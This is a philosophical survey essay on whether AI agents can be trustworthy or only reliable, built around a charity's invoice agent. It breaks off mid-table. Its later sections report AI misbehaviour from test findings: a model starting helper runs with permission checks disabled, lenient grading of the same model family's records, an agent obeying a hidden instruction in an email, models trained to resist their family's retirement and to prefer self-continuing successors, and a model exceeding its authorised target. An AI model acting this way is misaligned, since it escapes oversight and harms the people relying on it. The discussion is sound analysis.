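Simpson doubts that more work would produce an agreed definition of trust, even if philosophers have spent far less effort on trust than on knowledge. Defenders of a definition tend to answer a counterexample by asking whether it is really a case of trust, and the argument then shows only that people use the word differently. Jones agrees that trading intuitions about cases has not brought philosophers closer to agreement, but she thinks we should ask what we need the concept for and keep the account that serves that purpose, instead of accepting every ordinary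 use. Her approach is reasonable if the concept has one main purpose, but if people need it both for hiring bookkeepers and for forgiving old friends, Simpson's position looks stronger.

Simpson's pluralism about trust doesn't imply that trustworthiness comes in several kinds, since different attitudes could all be directed at the same property. Clark (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that trustworthiness does come in several kinds. For Clark, it consists of whatever features of a person reduce, through her own efforts, the vulnerabilities we face as limited and social beings. Because we are vulnerable in different ways, we need different kinds of trustworthiness from different people. In dealings with a business, where reliance matters most, Clark thinks trustworthiness depends on how the business responds after offering its reliability to others as a reason to act.

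This seems right for the charity. The treasurer needs a bookkeeper who is competent and steadily disposed to do what the job commits her to, but the bookkeeper doesn't have to love the treasurer or be exceptionally virtuous. For the regular bills, competence and that steady disposition may be enough. But when the landlord's bank details change on the day the rent is due, the bookkeeper can no longer work out what to do from the terms of her job. It then matters whether she cares that the charity is counting on her, because that will lead her to ring the landlord before she pays anyone.

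Shemmer notes that several of these requirements remain in dispute, including whether the trustee must realise that someone is trusting her. The table lists what each account requires of a trustee, and a pluralist can accept more than one row. Some authors defined trust but not trustworthiness, so their entries are inferences from what they wrote about trust.

| Account | Competence | Motive | Awareness of being relied on | Commitment | Responsibility |
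|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Gambetta) | As far as success depends on it | Any that makes success likely enough | No | No | No |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | Yes | Self-interest that takes in the truster's interests | Usually, since she must know what the truster expects | No | No |
| Goodwill (Baier, early Jones) | Yes | Goodwill towards the truster or what she has entrusted | Not for Baier; for early Jones, the thought of it should move her | No | Not stated, but she must have a will |
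| Virtue (Potter) | Yes | Settled good character | Usually, since she responds to others' trust | Not as a separate condition | Yes |
| Participant stance (Holton) | Yes | None in particular | No | No | Yes |
| Responsiveness (later Jones, McGeer and Pettit) | Yes | Several will do, but not fear, indifference or ill will | For Jones, she must be able to recognise it; for McGeer and Pettit, she must know | No | She must be able to act for reasons |
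| Commitment-keeping (Hawley) | Enough to do what she is committed to | None in particular | No | Yes, explicit or implicit | She must be able to have commitments |
| Fulfilling obligations (Kelp, Simion) | Enough to fulfil them | None in particular | No | An obligation, whether or not she undertook it | She must be able to have obligations |

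## Whether an artificial agent can be trustworthy or only reliable

Philosophers developed nearly all of these accounts with people in mind. If the charity buys an AI agent instead of hiring a bookkeeper, the requirement of competence still applies easily, since software can match invoices to orders well or badly. It is much less clear that software can have goodwill, commitments or responsibility for what it does. Some philosophers conclude that calling an AI system trustworthy is a category mistake. In their view, an agent that pays a forged invoice is unreliable but not untrustworthy, because the concept of trustworthiness doesn't apply to AI systems.

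Their argument has three premises:

1. We can trust only what is able to betray us.
2. Only something that is capable of goodwill towards us, or responsible for what it does, is able to betray us.
3. AI systems are neither.

If all three are true, we cannot trust AI systems. Being trustworthy means being worthy of trust, so they cannot be trustworthy either, however well they work.

### Ryan's argument

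Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the fullest statement of this argument. He criticises the ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" published in 2019 by a European Commission expert group. The group wanted three things to be trustworthy: the technology, the people and organisations that design and use it, and the wider systems of people and machines around it. The guidelines' requirements include technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Ryan does not object to trusting the people and leaves room for trusting the organisations, but he rejects trusting the technology. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

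AI can meet some of Ryan's conditions for trust. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, the car can be good at driving, and she is vulnerable to it. But on most accounts, a truster also expects the trustee to act from a suitable motive and may feel betrayed if it fails. Ryan thinks AI meets neither of these further conditions.

His argument about betrayal relies mainly on examples. He says that a dog that tears up the couch, or a lift that is out of order, can disappoint us but not betray us. In a longer example, the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot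 of betraying him, since its programming left it no choice.

Ryan's argument about motive has two versions. On goodwill accounts, the trustee must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan argues that only something with conscious feelings can be moved in this way. A system could act just as a caring person would without anything mattering to it. Other accounts stress what the trustee *ought* to do. On these, the trustee must be something that can appropriately be blamed, and it must be able to judge whether what it is trusted to do is right. In Ryan's example, a friend asks you to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. To be a good trustee, you have to see that you should not keep this secret.

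AI satisfies risk-assessment accounts of trust, on which motives are irrelevant. Ryan replies that these accounts describe reliance rather than trust. Following O'Neill, he observes that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but we don't expect them all to trust the same people. For example, former enemies sometimes sign peace treaties despite a record of broken promises.

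Ryan's case is strongest on goodwill, since few people would claim that an invoice program cares about the charity, but it is weaker on responsibility. Some writers hold that nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm done by a system that learns and acts in ways its makers could not control. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He is surely right, but this doesn't show that the car bears no responsibility. When a delivery driver causes a crash through carelessness, the driver and the employer may both be responsible. Ryan needs a separate reason for thinking that an AI system can't bear any responsibility itself, and he mostly points to the bad effects of saying that it can.

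Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, also concludes that AI systems can be reliable but that we can't trust them. His main worry is practical, that AI will displace doctors' authority and put patients' trust in doctors at risk. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, points out that this could happen whether or not anyone can genuinely trust AI. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, therefore separates the claim that we *cannot* trust AI, on which trusting it is a category mistake, from the claim that we *should not*.

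### Ropes, ladders and the ground

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) gives two ways to explain everyday talk of trusting a car or a phone if we can trust only agents. The speaker may be using a metaphor, as a lecturer does when she says that her laptop loves to crash while she teaches. Or the speaker may be mistakenly attributing agency to the object. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, accepts that people really trust ladders but thinks they are making this mistake.

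Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, use the motto of the United States, "In God we trust", to argue against the premise about betrayal. A believer who thinks that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good sees no risk that God will betray her, but it would be strange to deny that she trusts him. This seems to be a good counterexample, but it does little to show that software can be trusted, because the God she trusts has abundant goodwill. Someone could give up the premise about betrayal and still insist that trust requires a trustee who cares.

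Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also denies this. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she argues that the most basic kind of trust comes before we can form justified beliefs. On her account, we place this trust in our senses, objects and surroundings as well as in people, without assuming goodwill or commitment. She may be right about how thinking begins, but a treasurer comparing two products can already form justified beliefs and wants to know whether either product deserves her trust.

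Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, agrees that betrayal is the sign of trust but denies that it takes goodwill or responsibility to betray someone. He takes trusting something to mean relying on it without questioning whether it is reliable. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step, but she tests it first, so she doesn't trust it and is glumly disappointed if it gives way. If solid-looking ground collapses while she is thinking about something else, she feels something much sharper, which Nguyen thinks is rightly called betrayal. In his view, trusting a thing makes it part of how we function, so when it fails we feel betrayed, as we might by our own shaky hands or faltering memory.

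Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in agents, and he doesn't suggest that the ground deserves moral criticism. Ryan could accept this and still say that AI lacks the kind of trustworthiness people have. Viehoff doubts that the two views can be reconciled this way, because they disagree about the same cases. Kant's neighbours trusted him by Nguyen's definition once they had stopped thinking about whether he would appear on time, but Baier used them as her example of people who merely relied on him.

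The unquestioning attitude is also of limited help to the treasurer because it is an attitude of the truster. A rope is presumably worthy of it if the rope is dependable enough that nobody needs to keep checking, which is just a high degree of reliability. Nguyen can explain what changes when the treasurer stops reading the agent's daily report, but the change is in the treasurer rather than the agent.

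### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the machine. They start from their general view that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions. For example, a heart that beats at the wrong rate is not working as it should, and this "should" doesn't require the heart to have a mind.

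An artefact's *design function* comes from what its designers intended, and its *etiological function* comes from a history of success. People still make knives, for example, partly because earlier knives cut things, which was useful to their owners. The two functions usually agree, but Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function takes priority when they don't. Their main example is a cancer-diagnosis system that does everything its design requires, but the design is flawed and leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. Such systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so this one fails to do what it should and is less trustworthy than a rival that can recognise the simplest ones.

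They argue that Hawley's commitment account gets this case wrong. If an AI system's commitments come from its design, the flawed system has kept all of them. Hawley might reply that the system took on further commitments by being a cancer-diagnosis system, much as a person does by accepting a job. But a kind of product, unlike a particular product, has no design, so it is unclear where these further commitments could come from. Hawley also allows that an agent can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, but a self-driving car that would never commit to taking anyone anywhere is not trustworthy.

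On the function account, a system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its functional obligations to perform that task. We can truly call it "trustworthy" without qualification if it comes close enough to this maximum by the standards of the conversation. Simion and Kelp think this account gives a reason for including or excluding items on lists like the EU group's. For instance, a credit-scoring system should be explainable because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

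Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, grants that machines can have obligations of this thin kind, since denying it would mean denying either that AI systems have functions or that functions create norms. He asks which functions count. A cancer-diagnosis system has the *representational* function of showing accurately how things are. So does FaceNet, which identifies faces in images. But many AI systems have other functions. DeepMind optimised AlphaCode to solve practical coding problems. ChatGPT, as Carter described it in early 2023, favoured fluent conversation over accuracy where the two conflicted. YouTube's recommender exists to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue.

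Simion and Kelp therefore face a dilemma. If every function counts, the YouTube recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching as well as possible, even though researchers have found that it recommends a disproportionate amount of conspiracy material. If only representational functions count, the recommender does not qualify as trustworthy, but neither do AlphaCode and most other AI systems. The account would then classify far too many systems as untrustworthy and could not distinguish a useful coding tool from a spreader of conspiracy theories.

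In their 2024 reply, Kelp and Simion agree that counting only representational functions would be a mistake, and they accept the consequence of counting all functions. The recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss has ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. In their view, moral norms determine whether and how we should use the recommender, but not how trustworthy it is.

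Kelp and Simion also answer three other critics:

- Rune Nyrup shares Carter's worry about harmful functions. He proposes that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in, as it plays a human-like role there. Kelp and Simion reply that factory machines have also taken over human roles, and it is implausible that moral norms apply to them.
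- Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion agree that a satnav nobody ever installs breaches no obligation. It ought to guide people only when it is running normally in normal conditions. Choi also thinks that someone disposed to do more than duty requires is more trustworthy than someone who isn't. They answer with two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker every Friday. Parents might prefer that nursery without finding it more trustworthy.
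- Fei Song defends the goodwill account. On her view, current AI can only be reliable, but we can trust a whole network of people and machines if the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works, as in cases of systemic racism.

Song also objects that, on the function account, AI systems could betray us. Kelp and Simion accept that they can. They suggest that we feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, when someone fails to do what we were entitled to expect *of* them. Since an AI system's function entitles us to expect things of it, the system can betray us by malfunctioning, even if it has no goodwill.

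The claim about betrayal is the least convincing part of Kelp and Simion's defence. A smoke alarm ought to sound when there is a fire, but it doesn't owe this to the people asleep upstairs. If it fails to sound, their complaint is against the manufacturer or the landlord. The babysitter who fails to turn up did owe it to the parents to come. Functions can explain why the alarm ought to sound, but betrayal seems to require that someone was owed something. Kelp and Simion could drop the claim, since they doubt that trust requires the possibility of betrayal anyway. They could still distinguish trustworthiness from performing as expected, because the flawed diagnosis system performs as its designers expect but doesn't do what such systems are for.

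Their reply to Carter is consistent, but calling a system trustworthy then means less than the EU group wanted. The group's requirements include the wellbeing of society, whereas on this account a system can be perfectly trustworthy at something that harms society. The charity would have a similar problem if customers kept renewing their invoice agents because the agents are fast, and few customers noticed the odd overpayment. Speed might then explain why such agents continue to exist better than accuracy does, and it would be unclear whether an agent that sometimes overpays is failing in its function. A new kind of agent has no history, so its only obligations would come from its design, and the problem of the badly designed diagnosis system would return.

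Kelp and Simion also argue that we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy. They say that AI is better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that people will suffer if they refuse to use it because they don't trust it. This is a reason to show people how accurate the systems are, but it isn't evidence that the systems are the sort of thing that can be trustworthy.

### Discretion, and the people behind the machine

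Nickel thinks Ryan is wrong to assume that trusting AI means crediting it with moral or emotional characteristics it lacks. On Nickel's account, to trust something is to give it discretion over a matter of value because we predict that it will do its job and also think that it should. Discretion is the authority to answer a question that no rule has settled in advance. A hospital doctor might once have used the available data and her own observations to decide whether a frail patient should have some treatment. If she now relies mainly on a colour-coded risk score, she has handed part of her discretion to the software.

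Someone who trusts the software expects it to do a decent job because that is what it is for, so she needn't suppose that it has feelings. Her trust creates a moral obligation, but the software is, in Nickel's phrase, "the object, but not the bearer" of that obligation. The people who designed and deployed the software invited her trust, and they owe it to her to make sure the software does its job. Such invitations can be deliberate. Nickel quotes advice to developers that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people start trusting it.

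Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust more simply. On their definition, a doctor trusts an AI system once she relies on it without continuing to monitor it. Nickel objects that this would leave the doctor with only herself to blame if relying on the system proved unwise. His own account explains why the designers may also be to blame.

Nickel's view fits the charity's case, because the charity gives the agent this kind of discretion when it lets the agent deal with the landlord's new bank details. By selling the agent for this purpose, the company has taken on an obligation to make sure the agent handles such cases properly. But if the treasurer handed over the account only because she had no other good option, Nickel would say she was not trusting the agent.

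Nickel leaves open whether the agent is itself something we trust. He sketches a view on which the designers exercise the discretion through the software. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the field, Durán and Pozzi (2025) attribute to Margit Sutrop the stronger view that trust in AI is really trust in the people who design and develop it. Sanford Goldberg says much the same about products in general. On his account, if you feel betrayed when your phone fails, your complaint is against the company. One can hold this view and accept every premise of the category-mistake argument. Ryan says something similar about eBay, whose users rely on the website and its algorithms but can trust the company.

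Nguyen gives two reasons for thinking that we don't trust only the makers. Many machine-learning systems work in ways that even their makers don't understand. And a climber with an old rope wants to know whether that particular rope will hold after all the use it has had, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. In the same way, the treasurer might be sure that the company is honest and still doubt that its agent can spot a forged invoice, although Ryan would say that this is a doubt about reliability.

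### Agents that give undertakings

Most of the systems discussed in this literature classify images, score risks or recommend videos. The agents of 2025 and 2026 accept instructions in ordinary language, state what they are going to do, and then act for hours. An invoice agent might write on Monday that it will hold any invoice with changed bank details until the treasurer confirms them, and then hold such an invoice on Thursday. A tumour classifier does not say what it will do and then do it, so these agents reopen the question of whether AI lacks everything that trustworthiness requires.

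Several philosophers who doubt that AI can be trustworthy leave open the possibility that some artificial agents could be. Ryan restricted his argument to "narrow" AI, made for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. Jones, whose early goodwill account he uses, wrote in 1996 that we can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she understood having a will broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Song allows that future AI might have the right kind of agency and goodwill. Others think that AI already has enough agency. Durán and Pozzi describe a group of accounts on which AI systems have minimal agency, have intentions in a thin sense, and can bear commitments.

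If trustworthiness requires felt concern, the new agents give us no new reason to think an artificial agent can be trustworthy. Ryan had already granted that a system might act just as we do without caring about anything, so he would say that an agent acting considerately for six hours is not evidence of feeling.

Jones's later account is more favourable to the agents, since it requires the trustee to treat being counted on as a compelling reason to act and doesn't mention feelings. Suppose the treasurer tells the agent that the charity will lose its office if the rent is late again, and the agent moves the rent to the front of the queue and queries the new bank details at once. It has adjusted its behaviour to her dependence on it. Even if it does so only because of its training, that can't be enough to disqualify the response, because a human bookkeeper also had to learn to take other people's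 dependence seriously. It matters more whether the agent responds to dependence steadily, including when nobody has told it to and when another goal would be easier to reach by ignoring her. We could find this out only by observing the agent.

On Hawley's account, the question is whether the agent has a commitment. Its message on Monday reads like one, but so does "change given" on a ticket machine, and the machine hasn't promised anything, although the firm that runs it may have. To have a commitment, it seems, an agent must be able to recognise an undertaking as its own, let that undertaking limit what it does later, and answer for breaking it. An agent that keeps a record of Monday's message, and on Thursday declines a conflicting request because of it, does some of this. But if it pays the forged invoice anyway, it has no money to repay the charity and no job to lose. At present, it is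 more natural to say that the company has made a commitment through its agent, as it might through a letter.

Tavani excused his robot chauffeur because its program left it no alternative. This excuse is less convincing for a new agent that compares several options in writing before choosing one, in a case for which nobody wrote a rule. But Ryan already knew that AI systems could surprise their creators, and being hard to predict doesn't make something responsible. Part of the point of blaming people is to get them to see what they did wrong and act differently. An agent fooled by a forged invoice can describe its mistake correctly, but the next one may fool it in the same way unless someone changes the model, its instructions or the records it works from. For now it makes more sense to blame those who can make these changes, though that could change if companies build and run agents differently.

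### What depends on the answer

Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust would serve us best. He thinks it would not matter which concept people chose if everyone shared it and knew what they meant by it, but in practice people don't share one. He also points out that reserving trust for agents limits our ability to *distrust* AI. Suppose the invoice agent steers the charity towards suppliers who pay the company a commission. It may do this very reliably, so the treasurer would be wrong to call it unreliable, and she would naturally say that she doesn't trust it. Ryan could reply that she should distrust the company instead, which is fair if she can tell that the company arranged this.

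The answer also affects how we should treat an agent's apology. Durán and Pozzi note that we can rightly demand an explanation or an apology from a doctor or friend who breaks our trust, but that demanding an apology from a car would be inappropriate. If the agent can only be reliable, its apology for a mistaken payment may help the treasurer find the error, but there is nobody for her to forgive. If it can be trustworthy in the way a bookkeeper can, her resentment may be justified and the agent may owe her an apology. The company may owe her one in either case.

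Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy will let companies escape responsibility for it. Nickel doubts that treating AI like a person has this effect, and thinks the number of people involved in designing, deploying and maintaining a system better explains confusion about responsibility. Neither would accept a company's excuse that its agent had made its own decision. Whether philosophers call the agent trustworthy doesn't affect how often it pays the wrong account or whether the charity gets its money back, which depends on the contract and the law. A treasurer who agreed with Ryan and one who agreed with Kelp and Simion would both want to know how the agent had handled the last hundred invoices with changed bank details.

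## Which part of an AI system is being trusted

When the treasurer asks how "the agent" handled its last hundred invoices, it is not obvious what she is asking about. A bookkeeper is one person from week to week, so nobody needs to say which part of her the charity trusts. An AI agent offers at least six candidates for the trustee:

- The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. Many products can run on the same model.
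- The configured model is that file together with its written instructions, the safeguards that block some requests, and the software that supplies its tools and memory. Engineers call this software a harness.
- The character is the personality that users meet, say "Penny, your accounts assistant", with a name and a steady manner.
- A run is one continuous stretch of work, such as Thursday's batch of invoices.
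- A group of runs shares out a job. One run might read the invoices, another check the bank details and a third make the payments.
- The provider's service is what the charity pays for each month, including updates, monitoring and people who answer complaints. It may involve two companies, since the one that sells the agent may rent the model from another.

"The agent is trustworthy" can be true of one of these and false of another.

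### One model in two products

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its testing of the models, the two have "identical model weights". Fable is available to the public, and its safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect requests in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity and intervene. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users.

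Whether Fable or Mythos is more trustworthy depends on who is relying on it and for what. Someone worried about strangers getting help with a biological weapon has more reason to rely on Fable, while a vetted laboratory that studies dangerous viruses has more reason to rely on Mythos, because Fable may refuse part of its work. Neither difference comes from the weights. Instructions matter too, since Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

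The safeguards can also change which model responds. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how an earlier version, Fable 5, passed risky requests to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested a similar arrangement for Fable 5.1 in about 720 simulated investigations. Opus 4.8 took over after cybersecurity blocks, and Claude Opus 5 took over after blocks in biology and AI research. The system behaved slightly worse on several measures, which Anthropic attributes to conversations that passed to a less well-behaved model. Such a model is also less able to help with anything dangerous. A user who has carefully studied Fable's model may therefore be relying on a different one halfway through a conversation.

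### The same model with a different memory

Safeguards affect an AI system's conduct, and recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that its competence also depends on more than the model. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives two scores for one model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

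The difference came from the harness. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compressed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The two best scores came at different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains little of the gap:

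| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the better memory and no reasoning effort than with the worse memory and maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect of similar changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

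The treasurer is buying the model together with the software that runs it. If the seller's software throws away the model's earlier reasoning, she gets a model that works without it, and she can't tell this from the model's name in the brochure. One could still reasonably say that Astra had the ability all along and that the Standard harness concealed it, much as a good bookkeeper would look bad if someone cleared her desk every evening. ARC Prize itself says that one harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with its maker's own tools. Journalists have also overlooked this difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% that Sol scored with the other harness.

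### Runs that check each other

Two runs of the same configured model can also behave differently. Suppose Thursday's run follows a hidden instruction in an email to pay a new account, while Wednesday's run, which never saw the email, paid everyone correctly. A company might have a second run check the first, but that helps less if the two share a weakness.

Anthropic looked for one such weakness by asking its models to grade records of unacceptable behaviour. It sometimes told them that another instance of Claude had produced the record, and sometimes that a different leading model had. Mythos 5.1 graded the same record more leniently when told that Claude had produced it. The difference was only about 0.1 points out of 10, which would rarely change a decision about an invoice, but adding more checkers does not remove a bias that they all share.

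A group of model runs can also lack a restriction that its members normally have. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model started helper runs with their permission checks switched off. Someone who examined only the main run would have missed this.

### When two systems count as the same

If one model can be part of several systems, we need some other way to count them. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes to do it by trustworthiness. He starts from a system's "techno-function", meaning what it does and what it uses to do it, such as predicting credit risk from financial records. Systems with the same techno-function belong to the same kind. Take a system *x* at time *t*₁ and a system *y* at time *t*₂, where both went into use together. They are the same system of that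 kind if and only if:

1. both belong to the kind at those times;
2. they have equal trustworthiness profiles, meaning the same list of requirements, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%";
3. they have equal trustworthiness levels, written τₓ(*t*₁) = τᵧ(*t*₂), where τ measures how well a system is meeting its requirements at a given time.

We compare a system at two times to judge whether it has survived a change. In Ferrario's simplest example, the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if lower. A system that slips from 96% to 91% therefore counts as the same system, but one that slips from 91% to 89% does not.

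Two systems count as identical if they meet the same requirements equally well, whatever they are made of. Two parcel-sorting machines that run on different models can therefore be identical, though Ferrario grants that the warehouse's managers would find this hard to accept. Two copies of an X-ray tool stop being the same system when one hospital retrains its copy carefully and another neglects its own. A chatbot becomes a second system when a company adapts it for another country with extra safety requirements. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would also be two systems if their safeguards count among their requirements.

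Suppose an update changes only how the invoice agent handles invoices with new bank details, which make up one in a hundred. Before the update, the agent handled 98% of invoices correctly, whether or not the details had changed. Afterwards it does just as well with ordinary invoices but gets only half of those with new details right, so its overall accuracy falls to about 97.5%. If its only requirement was to handle 95% of invoices correctly, it passes all three of Ferrario's conditions and is the same system, although it has become dangerous with exactly the invoices that thieves send. If it also had a separate requirement about new bank details, and failing any requirement lowers the level, the same update makes it a different system.

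Ferrario would probably accept this result, since he thinks the identity of AI systems depends on the people who design and use them, and he says there is no universal standard for writing the requirements. He also lets us define kinds as narrowly as we like. The treasurer could therefore consider the agent separately as a payer of regular bills and as a checker of new bank details. After the update, she has the same payer but a new checker. This seems the most useful version of the proposal, because she trusted the agent to do particular things.

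Ferrario's account has an awkward consequence, though. After a bad update, she can't strictly say that her agent has become less trustworthy, as she will want to, because the old agent stopped existing when its level fell and a worse one replaced it. An update that raised the level would also end the old agent.

The account is also unclear about repairs. Ferrario imagines a fitness app whose level falls because of a bug and returns to the original when engineers replace its model. He concludes that the repaired app is a new system. But his formal conditions compare only two moments, and the app has the same function, requirements and level before the bug and after the repair. He mentions that a system needs a continuous path between the two moments, which would support his conclusion, but the formal conditions leave this out.

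### Who made Monday's promise?

Ferrario's conditions apply to spam filters as much as to agents that write messages, so they don't help with commitments. On Monday, the agent wrote that it would hold invoices with new bank details. If that was a commitment, whatever made it must still exist on Thursday to keep or break it. Philosophers have recently argued about what people are talking to when they use a language model. They are mostly interested in minds, but their answers have consequences for promises too.

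Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion is an illusion and only the written record continues, because ten replies in one conversation may come from ten data centres. Keeling and Street (2026) quote the passage in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. If Birch is right, Monday's message had no lasting author, and anyone looking for a party to the promise has to look to the company.

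The trained model does last from Monday to Thursday. Goldstein and Levinstein answer several objections to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, though they do not think the evidence is decisive. But a single model may serve thousands of customers. It could tell one charity that it will hold such invoices and another that it will pay them. Ordinary use doesn't alter the weights, so neither promise would leave a trace in the model, and it is hard to treat the weights as bound by both.

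David Chalmers considers several candidates for what we talk to when we use a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists them: the model, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a thread that links the steps of one conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses virtual entities bound to threads of conversational memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, explains the idea with his example of an online shopping cart. Several computers around the world may store the cart, but the shopper has only one.

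On this view, whether anyone can break Monday's promise depends on the software. If Thursday's run begins with an empty memory, whoever made the promise no longer exists. If it continues Monday's thread, the same virtual entity still exists and can keep or break the promise. Chalmers credits this entity only with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", so perhaps it can make only quasi-promises. Congdon complains that we eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief, and the treasurer could likewise complain that we have to decide whether a quasi-promise is a promise.

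Keeling and Street defend the view that the character is real. They think it exists in the conversation, as the user and the model each anticipate what the other will do, rather than inside the model, where Birch looked for it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they say a mind is real if we can't predict efficiently what will happen without attributing beliefs and desires to it. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons, the friends' minds explain the game well enough, so the queen and the bard have no minds of their own. Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character has no such simpler explanation, though they present this as plausible rather than proven.

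A character of this kind could survive a change of model halfway through a conversation, so "Penny" might make a promise through one model on Monday and keep it through another on Thursday. But an invoice agent does much of its work while nobody is talking to it. If a character needs a user to help sustain it, Penny may not exist when the agent sends a payment.

Others deny that Monday's message had any literal meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models lack these intentions. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe, and the chatbot's words as meaningful only within the fiction. Monday's promise would then bind the agent no more than the queen's promise to the bard binds the person playing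 her. On Nickel's view the company would still be bound, because it invited the user's trust.

Asking an agent what it is won't settle which part of it is being trusted. In a conversation printed in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), when Claude learns that a second instance is running in another window, it replies that both may be "equally valid manifestations" of it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found that training can easily change such answers. They trained separate versions of each of five models to say that "I" refers to its weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The original models accepted an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. The versions trained to identify with their weights did so in 70%, and those trained to identify with a running process never did.

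A company could perhaps use this method to train an agent to identify with its whole family of models, so that it treats its predecessors' promises as its own. Hao and Ho didn't test promises, but they found reasons to be careful. When they asked models to approve the retirement of their family, the versions trained this way refused 27 percentage points more often than the originals. When asked to configure a more capable successor, the trained versions chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 48% of answers, compared with 4% for the originals, which nearly always chose a successor that followed the operator. These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, so they don't show what a working agent would do.

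### After the update

Suppose the company replaces the agent's model on Wednesday. Penny keeps the same name and manner, and the treasurer gets an email about "improvements". The charity still has the same service and perhaps the same character, but the trained model is different, and so the configured model is too.

Such a change can greatly affect how an agent behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This is the company's own test, and although Astra did better than Sol, an update could also make an agent worse.

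The treasurer relies on the configured model to read the invoices and decide which to pay. After the update, her reasons for relying on it hold only for tasks it still handles as before. Whether she can identify those tasks from old test results is a separate problem. The new model didn't make Monday's promise, and may have no record of it unless the company's software passes on the old messages. The company chose to change the model and controls what the new one remembers. So if a forged invoice gets through on Thursday, it is most natural to say that the company has broken its word, even if everyone who worked there when the charity signed up has since left.

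## Whether an organisation can be trustworthy

If a company can break a promise after everyone who made it has left, the promise must have been the company's and not just theirs. Many philosophers accept this. They call an organisation a *group agent* if it makes and acts on decisions that don't reduce to those of its individual members. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea in *Group Agency* (2011), and a well-known argument for it starts from how committees vote.

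### How a group can disagree with most of its members

Suppose the charity's three trustees have to decide whether to buy the invoice agent. They agree to buy it if and only if it is accurate enough and the bank account would be secure. Their opinions are as follows.

| | Accurate enough? | Account secure? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
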